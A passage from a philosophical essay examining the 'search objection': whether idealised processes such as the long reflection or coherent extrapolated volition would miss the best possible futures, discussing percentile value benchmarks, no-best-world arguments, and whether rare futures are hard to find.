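# Would an idealised process for choosing values miss the best possible futures because they are hard to find?

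## What is the objection, and what is it an objection to?

An idealised process for choosing values is a procedure for deciding what to value, and which long-run future to pursue, under much better conditions than today's. Those who carry it out would know far more than anyone does now, have as much time as they needed, and face no pressure from rivals or emergencies. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that humanity should leave its largest and least reversible choices, such as what to do with other star systems, to such a process.

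The main reason for waiting is that people have often been wrong about morality. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the philosopher William MacAskill points to Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics but still thought slavery justified. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as abhorrent. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in defence of waiting, adds that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that settlers leaving today might take factory farming.

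According to the search objection, the process must fall short of the best futures even if it corrects every moral error of this sort. The reason given is that there are so many possible futures, and so few of the best ones, that even a wise and patient search would miss them.

### Four proposals

The best known proposal is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord makes the second of three phases in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* lists the phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of permanent catastrophe and keeps it low, then reflects on what it wants, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. The economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the whole proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), notes that suggested lengths run from centuries to a million years.

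Coherent extrapolated volition is an older and more technical idea. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what human beings would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wanted to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. A later statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes this as the "literally optimal" thing to do with such a system, provided its builders can trust themselves to give it such a complicated goal.

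The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "good reflective governance" for a region of possible societies. A society in that region reasons well enough, and starts from good enough values, that it will eventually steer itself to something great. It also takes care to leave its successors at least as well equipped to decide.

The newest of the four is *Viatopia*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. In it, MacAskill defines viatopia as a society that has not yet reached a near-best future but is heading for one, even if nobody can yet describe that future. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take. MacAskill compares viatopia to the higher ground that lost travellers make for to survey the land before they know where to go.

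The long reflection, coherent extrapolated volition, good reflective governance and viatopia each describe a way of reaching a good choice without specifying the best society in advance. This is why *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk*, a draft essay, can treat the first three as competing ways to do the same thing. The long reflection is a procedure in which people debate for a very long time, and coherent extrapolated volition is one in which a machine calculates what people would want. Whether either procedure would end in one of the best futures is an open question, and the search objection is a pessimistic answer to it. Good reflective governance and viatopia, by contrast, include the good ending in their definitions. A society that was going to miss the near-best futures would not count as a viatopia, however wise and patient it was. The objection to viatopia must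 therefore be either that no society could meet the definition or that the conditions MacAskill expects to produce a viatopia would not produce one.

### A scale for the shortfall

To say that a process falls short, we need a scale for the value of futures, and Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) provide one in *No Easy Eutopia*. They imagine a well-informed probability distribution over all the ways the future could go, rank those ways from worst to best, and call a future at the 99.99th percentile a best feasible future. The chance of a better one is about one in ten thousand. A best feasible future has value 1, and extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has value 0. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

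Values between 0 and 1 are defined using gambles. A future F has value v if getting F for certain is as good as a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability v and extinction with probability 1 − v. The value of the gamble is v × 1 + (1 − v) × 0 = v. So a future fails to be mostly-great exactly when a fair coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

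John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory, developed this method. It gives a scale for any ranking of risky prospects that meets four conditions. The ranking must compare every pair of prospects, and it must be transitive. When one prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must rank equal to it. Finally, mixing two prospects in the same proportion with a third must not change their order. The method gives no numbers for a moral view on which some futures can't be compared.

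The scale is more demanding than it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy and free lives, at peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Whether this counts as mostly-great depends on whether one would give it up for the coin toss. In their illustration, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 if value has an upper limit, but 0.0001 if value grows without limit. Someone who held the unlimited view would prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

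A future can therefore "fall far short" without being bad. One worth 0.3 might delight everyone who lived in it. On this scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, so crossing a threshold adds no extra value.

### Three ways to miss

An idealised process could settle on the wrong values. Suppose that pleasure and the absence of pain are all that matters, but society concludes after much thought that satisfying desires is what matters. *For A Deep Reflection* uses this case to argue that a society could act on its mistaken theory and lose nearly all the value it might have had.

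The process could instead identify the right values but leave people not caring enough about them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of someone who is about to buy their partner a birthday present, but strongly suspects that countless years of ethical reflection would lead them to use the money differently. It is far from clear that this person would act on the conclusion of that reflection, or would want to.

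The remaining possibility is that the process leads society to the right values, and society is motivated by them but still does not find the best future. Suppose that the quality of conscious experience is all that matters, that society knows this, and that it devotes all its resources to creating good experiences. It must still learn which experiences are best and what sort of minds can have them. If the best ones belong to a kind of mind nobody has thought to build, society will fill its galaxies with worse experiences. The search objection is only about this kind of failure, which occurs even though nobody has made a mistake about ethics or acted selfishly.

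We should distinguish the standard for comparing futures from the future that does best by that standard. A society could have the right standard and still not find the best future, just as a chess player can know exactly what counts as checkmate and not see the mate on the board. One might reply that a society which does not know which experiences are best does not yet have the right values, but that would settle the question by definition, by counting a failure of search as a failure of values.

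An idealised process could also miss the best futures through caution, which can look like a failure of search. Yudkowsky's proposed AI system would require more agreement among people's improved wishes to steer humanity into a narrow range of possible futures than to keep humanity out of one. If the best futures form such a range, the system might find them but not pursue them because there is too little agreement. Yudkowsky intends this caution, and better search would not change it.

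### An assumption that skips the search

Most writers on idealised processes worry about values and motivation, and assume that the search will go well once both are in order. *Convergence and Compromise* makes this assumption openly. Its central question is whether there will be widespread, accurate and motivational convergence (WAM-convergence), in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are significantly moved to promote it. They must want the good *de dicto*, meaning that they want whatever is in fact best and would change their plans if they learned that something else was better.

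Forethought doubts that WAM-convergence will happen. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien and be unmoved by them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach exactly the same view. But Forethought also assumes, in a parenthesis and without argument, that a mostly-great future will follow if WAM-convergence does occur. It adds that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts were still more optimistic. They thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, discover what is truly valuable, come to care about it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about.

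People who accurately understand what makes the future good know the standard a future has to meet. The search objection is that they might still fail to find a future that meets it, which the parenthesis does not address. The same assumption is needed even without general agreement. Forethought's favoured route to a mostly-great future is for a minority who hold the correct view to trade with everyone else for resources, and that minority would also have to know what to do with them.

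The parenthesis can be defended. The essay asks about convergence under "reasonably good conditions", meaning conditions with no major blocker to producing a mostly-great future. If an impossible search counts as a blocker, the assumption is true by definition, and the open question is whether such conditions can ever exist. The blockers the essay discusses are extinction, a future shaped by evolutionary forces rather than deliberate choice, false beliefs about matters of fact, and early lock-in (a decision or state of affairs that later generations cannot reverse). It allows that there may be others still unknown. False beliefs come closest to a failure of search, but the worry there is mainly about ideas that win because they spread well, which is a different problem from a good option that nobody ever examines.

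Both essays compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an uninhabited island, an analogy that can include the missing question. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is larger, closer and more visible. *Convergence and Compromise* sums up the earlier essay as having shown that the island is small and far away. That summary leaves out visibility, which matters most to a crew with a sound ship and a strong wish to arrive but no chart.

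Parts of the objection are already in print, where they support other conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that computers could support a vast range of experiences, some of them "hard to even discover", to explain why people would disagree about which experiences are best. The same point could equally explain why people who agreed on everything might never find the best ones. *For A Deep Reflection* observes that the best things to do with the future may be strange and far from obvious, and takes this as a reason to reflect, since a society that did not would be unlikely to stumble on them. Both uses are fair, but the difficulty of seeing good options is also a reason to doubt that careful reflection will be enough to find them.

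The assumption in the parenthesis is at least weaker than the claim that a society which merely survives will very likely converge on a near-best form. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines that claim and finds it inadequate. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. His reasons concern values, motivation, bargaining and threats, so if the search objection is sound, the figure should be lower.

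### The argument in four steps

The search objection has no standard statement that its supporters and critics cite. The closest is a few sentences under a forum post, *Good v. Optimal Futures*. The post argues that some good futures are many orders of magnitude better than others. At the low end, humanity stays on Earth for a billion years with ten billion people in each century, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives. At the high end, a far greater number of simulated minds fill the galaxy. The post suggests that it may therefore be better to work for an optimal future than for a merely good one.

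A commenter, athowes, objected to the word "optimal" and suggested "great" instead. If the value of the future can take any amount in a continuous range, the probability of hitting the exact maximum seems to be zero, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on the board. The post's author granted that the future of simulated minds, which had looked about as good as possible, would be much better if it lasted longer. The author added that, with enough uncertainty about future technology, "maybe seeking to identify the optimal future is impossible".

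The remark is suggestive, but it differs considerably from the search objection. It rests on ignorance of future technology, and an idealised process would have overcome much of that ignorance. It is also about the single optimal future, and a process that only just missed the optimum would lose almost nothing. According to the same reply, values are the likely weak point, since strong forces should eventually lead humanity to use its resources well.

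*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay, raises a similar objection for a different reason. It questions whether the long reflection could discover the way to the optimal future, which would mean identifying a global maximum, an organisation of society better than every alternative. Its doubt is based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine values can conflict irreconcilably, as those of the classical world and of Christianity do in the essay's view. If Berlin was right, there is no single best way to organise society, whereas the search objection is that there is one but nobody will find it.

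What follows is therefore a reconstruction:

1. The best futures are a tiny share of the possible ones.
2. Any process, however idealised, can examine only some of the possible futures.
3. So an idealised process will miss the best futures.
4. So the future it chooses will fall far short of the best.

Even if the best futures are few and the search is incomplete, the search would not necessarily miss them. It would very probably miss them if it drew a modest number of futures at random. But a reader with an alphabetical directory of a million names can find any one of them in about twenty comparisons. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that even an idealised process would have too little guidance from the possible futures about where to look. Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for a narrow target does not supply this premise, because they ask how often society would reach a mostly-great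 future if nobody made a serious effort to promote the best outcomes.

The claim that a process can examine only some futures also depends on what examining involves. It is surely true if each future needs its own detailed study. But a process that can reject a whole class of futures because of one feature they share would examine far more of them.

Missing the best futures also does not imply falling far short of them. A process that arrives at a future worth 0.95 has missed the best feasible future but reached a near-best one, and a process that arrives at one worth 0.6 has lost a good deal but still reached a mostly-great future. To conclude that the loss is large, the argument needs the premise that the futures a careful search would find are worth much less than the ones it would overlook. Rarity does not imply this, because the very best futures might be extremely rare and only slightly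 better than many others.

The four steps also leave out whether the process would recognise the best future on examining it. Evaluation error (a gap between how good a future seems and how good it is) could make the process fail even after a complete search. This is a separate reason for pessimism and needs its own evidence.

Finally, the objection could be that an idealised process *must* miss the best futures, that it *probably* will, or that it *might*. The first claim means that no process with the knowledge, time and care described could find them, so one workable search method available to such a process would refute it. The second claim is weaker, but it still needs reasons to think that value is scattered among the possible futures in a way that defeats a guided search, and this requires some account of what makes futures good. The third is hard to deny, since nobody knows how value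 is distributed over the possible futures. It is enough to show that the parenthesis in *Convergence and Compromise* needs an argument, but not that the long reflection, or any of the other proposals, would fail. *Good v. Optimal Futures* says "maybe", and the four steps as they stand support nothing stronger.

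## Best compared with what?

Whether an idealised process falls short, as the search objection claims, depends on what we compare its result with. There are at least three possible benchmarks: the best world that physics allows, the best feasible future as Moorhouse and MacAskill define it, and the best future that the process itself could find. The same result can score close to zero against one of these and full marks against another.

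### The best physically possible world

The most demanding benchmark is the best history that the laws of physics permit. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that value has an upper limit if current physics is roughly right. Nothing travels faster than light, so we can only ever reach a finite amount of matter, and a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. They estimate that the region humanity could reach in the next 100,000 years, roughly the Milky Way, could store at most 10<sup>134</sup> bits, which allows at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>134</sup> possible states. That number is enormous but finite, so any complete ranking of those states has a top.

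An idealised process would almost certainly fall short of the best possible history, for reasons that have little to do with search. The best possible history presumably never included slavery, and a process that starts after slavery has happened can't undo it. It may not include a long reflection either. If people in it found the right future early and spent their time living well instead of deliberating, then a process that deliberates for a million years rules that history out. Strictly, a history that differed from the best one only in the position of one pebble would also fall short.

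The pebble is a negligible loss and the centuries of slavery are a great one, but neither is a failure of search. Someone who used this benchmark could correctly say that an idealised process must miss the best future, but every other way of running a civilisation would miss it too.

### The best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill's benchmark is the future at the 99.99th percentile, so it depends on how likely different futures are as well as how good they are. The likelihoods are those an observer would assign if they knew far more than anyone does now but still could not predict chaotic events.

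This benchmark can be well below the physical maximum. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The highest possible product is 1 however many factors there are, but the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64 with five factors and about 0.11 with ten. With ten factors, a future could therefore count as best feasible with only about a ninth of the value possible in principle.

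To see how this affects the search objection, suppose that an idealised process arises in 1% of futures and always reaches 10 units of value. Suppose also that one future in a million reaches 1,000 units in some other way, and that all the rest are worth less than 10. The 1,000-unit futures make up only 1% of the best 0.01% of futures, so the future at the 99.99th percentile is one that the process reaches. The benchmark is therefore 10 units, and the process scores 1. The 1,000-unit futures score 100, since scores can exceed 1.

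Now suppose that one future in a thousand reaches 1,000 units. Every future in the best one in ten thousand then reaches that value, so the benchmark is 1,000 and the process scores 0.01. The score has changed only because the odds of something better have changed. The process does exactly what it did before, and the people who live in the result are no worse off.

More generally, a process that reaches value *v* misses the mostly-great futures only if futures worth more than 2*v* have a combined probability of more than about one in ten thousand. An optimum that almost no history would find does not affect the benchmark. This is a problem for the search objection, because the harder the best futures are to find, the fewer histories will find them, and the less they count. The objection works only if there are futures that an idealised process would miss but that still come about fairly often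 by other means.

Luck is one way this could happen. Suppose the process arises in 1% of futures, and every run of it beats every future without it. The benchmark is then a run that only one run in a hundred would beat, and a typical run would fall far short of it if results varied widely. In the example where one future in a thousand is worth 1,000 units, suppose that all of these futures are lucky runs of the process. One run in ten then reaches 1,000 units, the average over all runs is 109 units, and the average score is about 0.11 rather than 0.01.

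The better futures could also come from societies that reflect very little. A sect might settle a galaxy and devote it to one strange kind of experience because its founder had a vision, and that experience might happen to be the best there is. A careful process might never find it. But it's hard to say whether the combined probability of such accidents is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, and how we should judge the process depends on the answer.

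The benchmark also depends on how likely the process is. If the process arose in only one future in 100,000, and no other future exceeded 4 units, the benchmark would be at most 4, and a process that reached 10 would score at least 2.5. A supporter of the objection might reply that this is an artefact of the percentile, and that missing a future a hundred times better is a great loss however unlikely that future was. This reply has some force, because the cut-off is a convention. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves use the 99.9th percentile when they put numbers on their toy model. If 1,000-unit futures had a probability of one in a million, moving the cut-off to one in ten million would lower a score of 1 to 0.01. Still, if the benchmark ignored likelihood altogether, it would again be the best physically possible world, which is no use for judging a process.

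### The best future the process could find

We could instead compare the result with the best future that the process itself could find. This comparison excludes futures that lie where the process would never look, so the process cannot fall short merely because the best futures happen to lie there. It might still fall short by stopping early, misjudging a good future it finds, or finding the best future within its range and then failing to bring it about.

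The standard depends on what "could find" means. If it includes finding something by luck, the standard is again the physical maximum, because a process that drew futures at random could find any of them. If it means "would find, given how this run actually went", the process can never fall short through search. A more sensible standard is what the best search method available to the process would find on average. A process that fell short of that would have used its means badly, and the people in charge could fairly be criticised. But the search objection is supposed to hold even when they search as well as anyone could.

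The objection is most informative when we compare futures with the best feasible one. *Convergence and Compromise* uses the same standard in the assumption the objection challenges, that agreement on the right values leads to a mostly-great future.

### Can every world be bettered?

All of this assumes that there is a best possible future. Many philosophers of religion deny that there is a best possible world. For any world full of happy creatures, there seems to be a better one with more happy creatures in it, so there would be no best possible world, just as there is no greatest prime number. Strickland (2005), in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, finds versions of this argument in Richard Swinburne and Alvin Plantinga, and remarks that its supporters rarely spend more than a sentence or two on it.

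Strickland agrees that happiness, virtue and the number of free creatures have no maximum, because a world without limits on space always has room for more creatures. But he replies that goods can conflict. Generosity requires someone in need. A varied world includes parasites, which make their hosts miserable, and uniform laws of nature allow accidents. Where goods conflict, we should look for the best compromise between them, as an aircraft designer trades payload against fuel efficiency. The world with the best compromise would be the best of all possible worlds.

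Even if two goods conflict, there may be no best compromise between them. Suppose the amounts of two goods always multiply to 1, and the value of a world is their sum. A world with 10 units of one good and 0.1 of the other is worth 10.1, a world with 100 and 0.01 is worth 100.01, and so on without end. There is a best compromise only if adding more of one good eventually removes more value than it adds. Strickland appeals here to a law of marginal returns, which may well hold for a single planet. But if one balance of happiness and virtue is best for a planet, two such planets would contain more of both, with no loss of variety or of uniformity in the laws. Strickland also assumes that space is unlimited, so we could keep adding planets.

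A better reply for the futures open to humanity is that the space within reach is limited. If Sandberg and Manheim are right, at some point there is no room for another happy creature. They concede that physics could be wrong in a way that allows infinite value, but reply that scientific revolutions have mostly refined earlier theories instead of discarding them, and that new physics has tended to tighten limits. Relativity, for example, forbids motions that classical mechanics allowed. These are good reasons to expect a limit, but they don't prove there is one, which leaves the question of how the search objection would change without it.

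### Falling short when there is no best

If there is no best future, every possible choice is worse than some other. Philosophers have studied whether this is a defect in the chooser when the chooser is God. Kierland and Swenson (2012), in *Ability-based objections to no-best-world arguments*, examine several arguments that a morally perfect creator could not exist if there were no best world. They imagine a being who knows everything, can do anything that is possible, and makes one of the possible worlds actual.

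One argument is that this being ought to choose a best world and fails to. But someone ought to do a thing only if they can, and nobody can choose a best world if there isn't one. Another argument is that failing to choose a best world is an imperfection, even if it breaches no duty. Kierland and Swenson reply that a failure shows an imperfection only if the agent could have avoided it. Both replies apply to an idealised process. If there is no best future, every process will fail to find one, so that failure is not a criticism of any of them.

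A comparative version of the argument is harder to dismiss. On this version, anyone who chooses a world when they could have chosen a better one is thereby imperfect. William Hasker objects that this also blames the agent for something unavoidable, since there will be a better world whatever the agent chooses. Kierland and Swenson side with William Rowe, who replies that the agent is faulted for choosing the particular world it did, which it could have avoided, even though it had to choose some world that another surpasses.

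Kierland and Swenson then offer an objection of their own. If the comparative argument is right, then for each world, perfection requires the agent not to choose it. Combined, these requirements mean the agent must choose no world at all, which is impossible, because even doing nothing leaves some world actual. They disagree about how to respond. Kierland thinks that requirements combine in this way only when there is a best option, and accepts that without one, an agent may be at fault whatever it does. Swenson finds it more plausible that some acceptable option must always be open, and concludes that the comparative argument fails.

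We don't need to settle their dispute to judge the search objection. The being they imagine knowingly passes over better worlds. An idealised process that never found a better future did not do that, so even the comparative argument gives no reason to blame it. The objection can still be that the process chose a future much worse than others that might have come about. This can be true even if nobody is at fault, just as seventeenth-century patients died for lack of antibiotics though their doctors were not to blame.

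"Much worse" still needs a standard, and the percentile benchmark can provide one even if there is no best future. Suppose that futures are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end, and that each value is half as likely as the one before. The 99.99th percentile is then 8,192. A process that reaches 8 falls far short, with a score of about 0.001, while one that reaches 8,192 scores 1, even though a future twice as good is possible.

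### Can a process miss a standard that it sets?

So far we have treated the ranking of futures as separate from the process for choosing values, but some philosophers think the two are connected. According to idealising subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. The idealised version might know all the relevant facts, imagine them vividly and reason without confusion. If a process of this kind determines what is good, it may seem unable to get the answer wrong.

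But the attitudes of an idealised self settle only how futures compare, so the process still has to find the future that ranks highest. A process might choose future A over future B, although it would have preferred a third future, C, if anyone had thought of it. It would then have missed a future that was better by its own standard.

A subjectivist could rule this out by defining the best future as whichever one the process ends up choosing. But then whether C is better than A would depend on whether somebody happened to think of C. If nobody did, A would count as best, even though the process would choose C over A as soon as somebody described C. Subjectivists more often give the idealised self full information, which would include every option. Such a self could not overlook the best future, but only because the definition assumes that the search is already complete. A society that carried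 out a long reflection would not have full information, and the search objection is about that society's choice.

Idealisation also might not produce one determinate ranking. People don't have a fixed list of ultimate goals that we could hold constant while adding knowledge. Their motives are tangled, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into consistent goals. So we can't identify the right procedure by checking that it leaves a person's goals unchanged, and we can't check its results against an independent moral truth, because on this view there is none.

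Full information may not settle which future is best. Someone torn between equality and total happiness could know every fact about two societies and still be unable to choose between them. The order in which people learn things might also affect their values. A person who studied economics and then spent ten years in a monastery could end up with different values than if they had done the two in reverse, even if they learned the same facts either way.

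If people's present preferences determined how to idealise them, those preferences would be beyond correction. People are also often as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and it's unclear why a wish about reflection should overrule any other wish. Asking the idealised self to choose the procedure is circular, and it excludes very little, since someone brainwashed by a cult might well look back on the experience as enlightenment. It's also unclear when reflection should stop, since another thousand years might overturn a conclusion that a century of reflection supports.

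These difficulties might matter less in practice than in theory, because different procedures could converge, or at least agree about a good deal. Few idealised versions of an ordinary decent person seem likely to want a future full of torture, for example. But a subjectivist should probably count on no more than partial agreement.

If there is only partial agreement, the search objection becomes harder to state. Each legitimate ranking has its own best feasible future, and the same result could score 0.9 on one ranking and 0.1 on another. The claim that the process had fallen far short would then be neither simply true nor simply false. The objection would be secure only if the process fell far short on every legitimate ranking. Suppose the process fills the galaxies with contented minds, but a kind of mind nobody thought of would have been far happier, freer and wiser on the same resources.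 People who disagreed about how to weigh happiness against freedom could still agree that the process had missed something much better.

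## Does being rare make a future hard to find?

The first of the four steps in the search objection has the most support in print. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that mostly-great futures, those with at least half the value of a best feasible future, are a narrow target. Their case is that some uses of resources may be worth far more than almost all others, and that a single flaw could remove most of a future's value.

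### Flaws that nobody notices

The flaws they have in mind could occur in a society that is rich, peaceful and free. One example is the treatment of digital beings, which would run on computers and could far outnumber biological people. If people could own them like any other software, most of the beings in existence might have much worse lives than they could have had. But if digital beings had full voting rights, they might soon control most of society, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important.

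Population size is another example. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the best use of a fixed stock of resources might be to support a vast number of beings with fairly low wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and the same population could have negative value. A society could also ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural or a threat to public order, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs today.

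Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on most of these issues there is no safe option that would guarantee a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. They add that severe, unnoticed flaws have been normal throughout history.

This is a good argument that a society could lose most of the value of its future by accident. But most of the examples are mistakes about ethics, which an idealised process is meant to correct. Philosophers have already described the main views about population size, and the hard part is working out which is right. People in a long reflection could spend centuries on that question without needing to look for new options.

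### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill use their toy model to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. In the model, value is the product of independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose that six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would make the future thirty times as valuable.

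Since each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so with *N* factors the average future is worth (1/2)<sup>*N*</sup>. With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. Most futures are worth less than the average, because a few very good ones raise it. Half of all futures in the model are worth less than 0.01. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the 75th percentile at 0.034 and the 99.9th at about 0.48.

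Their usual benchmark is the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 with five factors. As a rough standard, they suggest that a target is narrow if fewer than 1% of futures reach it. The choice of benchmark affects whether the target meets that standard. In the model, about 0.6% of futures reach half of 0.64, but about 1.6% reach half of a lower benchmark, 0.48. With ten factors and the 99.99th percentile, the share of mostly-great futures falls to about one in 1,200.

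The target is narrow mainly because the model multiplies the factors. If the value of the future were instead the average of the same five factors, the 99.99th percentile would be about 0.92, and about 62% of futures would be worth at least half of that. Mostly-great futures would be the usual result, even though each factor would be just as likely to go badly.

The evidence for multiplying is suggestive at best. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a few people are hundreds of times wealthier than others who do well on most of the same factors, as we would expect if those factors multiplied to produce wealth. They also describe someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. This person's wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone whose life is going equally well without the problem.

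But wealth is only a means to other things, and a weighted sum could explain the second example if freedom from depression had a large enough weight. We can tell the two apart by asking whether curing depression does more for someone whose life is otherwise going well, as a product implies, or adds the same amount to anyone's life, as a sum implies. A product seems closer to the truth for severe depression, which spoils enjoyment of nearly everything else. It's much less clear that a lack of diversity would spoil a future full of happy people in the same way.

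The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers can't be negative. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session about the essays, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they think them very unlikely. Including them would lower the average value of the future but would not make the best futures harder to find.

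### Rare when nobody is aiming

All of these percentages are for futures in which humanity survives but tries no harder than it does today to bring about the best outcomes, since that is how Moorhouse and MacAskill define a narrow target. A target can be narrow by this definition even if people usually hit it when they aim at it.

Suppose that people make a serious effort in a fifth of all futures and that half of these efforts succeed, while only 0.5% of futures without a serious effort are mostly-great. Then slightly more than 10% of all futures are mostly-great. If every effort failed, the figure would be 0.4%. The search objection is about how often serious efforts succeed, and we can't learn that from how rare mostly-great futures are without them.

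A combination lock shows that how hard something is to find doesn't depend only on how rare it is. A lock with six wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, has a million combinations, and only one opens it. Someone who has to guess whole combinations will need about 500,000 attempts on average. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, the right combination is just as rare, but they can set the wheels one at a time and open the lock after turning through at most sixty digits.

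The product model is like the lock that clicks, because raising any one factor makes the whole future better, whatever the other factors are. Suppose that each of five factors depends on a separate choice among a thousand options. There are 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, but a society could find the best one by examining 5,000 options, a thousand for each choice. A future that is one in a quadrillion would therefore be easy to find, as long as people can tell which option is better and the best option for one choice doesn't depend on the others.

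Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that their argument does not imply that humanity is unlikely to reach a near-best future, because something could guide society towards the target. Forethought likewise says it would be a mistake to infer from a narrow target that the expected value of the future is barely above zero. MacAskill raised his own estimate from less than 1%, in his book *What We Owe the Future*, to 5–10% after considering how people might come to aim at the target.

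### Flight and wings

Forethought gives two examples of rare things that came about anyway. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but engineers found some of them, and aircraft are now common. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but flight evolved in animals more than once. These examples show that rare things can be found, but how much we can infer from them about futures depends on why the search for flight succeeded.

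Aircraft engineers could test their designs. If an aircraft stayed on the ground or crashed, everyone could agree that it had failed, and the builder could change the wing and try again the following week. Engineers could also measure the lift from a wing that was not yet good enough, so they learned something from a failed design. They knew from the start that flight was possible, because they had seen birds.

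Wings evolved without anyone testing designs or wanting to fly. Animals that moved through the air slightly better left more offspring, and over many generations this produced wings. Forethought says it would be an extraordinary coincidence for society to hit a narrow target that nobody aimed at, unless something explained it, as reproductive advantage explains wings. Forethought considers similar explanations for good futures, such as everyone pursuing their own interests, but finds such motives too weakly connected to the best outcomes. So if good futures are to come about as aircraft did, some people will probably have to aim at them, and they will need a way to tell when they have failed.

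Complaints may be the closest thing a society has to a test flight, because they can show that something is wrong even to people who have no theory of what a good society is. Forethought observes that societies became less cruel and discriminatory partly because the people they wronged organised, protested and went on strike. But complaints only help those who can make them. Chickens can't organise, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. People who never come into existence can't complain that they were left out. Engineers might also build digital minds that willingly serve and even enjoy it, and these minds might not complain even if their servitude were bad.

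Contentment is no more reliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the pursuit of an ideal society to the hedonic treadmill, on which people get what they wanted, become used to it and then want something else. People in a near-best future might therefore still feel that much was missing, while people in a mediocre one might feel content, especially if they had engineered their own preferences, or their children's, to suit their lives.

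Moorhouse argues in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that it is much easier to train an AI system in a skill when there is plenty of uncontroversial data about which answers are right, and that there is no such data for moral reasoning because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. People trying to become better judges of futures would face the same problem.

Even a reliable test for whether a future is good would not be enough to find one of the best. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted twelve seconds, and their machine was nowhere near half as good as a modern airliner at transporting people. Later engineers closed that gap because they could compare aircraft by measuring speed, range and fuel use. A society that wanted more than common-sense utopia would also need a way to compare good futures, and nobody's suffering would draw attention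 to what was missing.

However, an idealised process could create its own tests. To compare two kinds of experience, people could have both, or create minds that could have both, and ask which was better. To compare two ways of organising society, they could try each in a few small settlements for several centuries. They could also look into the welfare of animals and digital minds without waiting for complaints. Such tests would be slower than a test flight and would depend much more on the judgement of whoever ran them. But people with a million years could run many of them, as long as they avoided irreversible choices in the meantime.

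The analogy with flight therefore works well for options that somebody has already thought of and can try on a small scale. It is weaker for a kind of mind that nobody has imagined. Engineers had seen birds fly, but nobody has seen such a mind in nature, and experiments on other minds may not lead anyone to it.

### Processes that decide well

An engineer who tests designs well will usually build many good aircraft. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a good process for governing the future would likewise usually make many good decisions. He argues that a society has to get many decisions right to come close to the best future open to it, and would almost never do so by chance. So nearly all great futures must be ones in which some process makes good decisions systematically.

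He largely accepts that good moral reasoning converges, so he also thinks that such a process would probably get nearly all of its decisions more or less right. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that such a process will arise, and therefore a reasonable chance of a great future. In his view, great futures are rare in the sense that very few combinations of decisions lead to them, but they are not especially improbable.

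Suppose a great future requires twenty correct choices, each between two options. A society that tossed a coin for each would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a process arises which makes each choice correctly 99% of the time. Such a process gets all twenty right with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, so the chance of a great future is about 8%. Only about one in 100,000 of these great futures would be due to luck. Even if the process had a one in a thousand chance of arising, luck would account for fewer than one in 800 great futures.

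This strongly supports the claim that great futures nearly always come from good processes, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that good processes nearly always lead to great futures. The process in the example usually succeeds only because we assumed that it gets each choice right 99% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, it would get all twenty choices right in only 12% of cases. At 70%, it would do so in fewer than one in a thousand.

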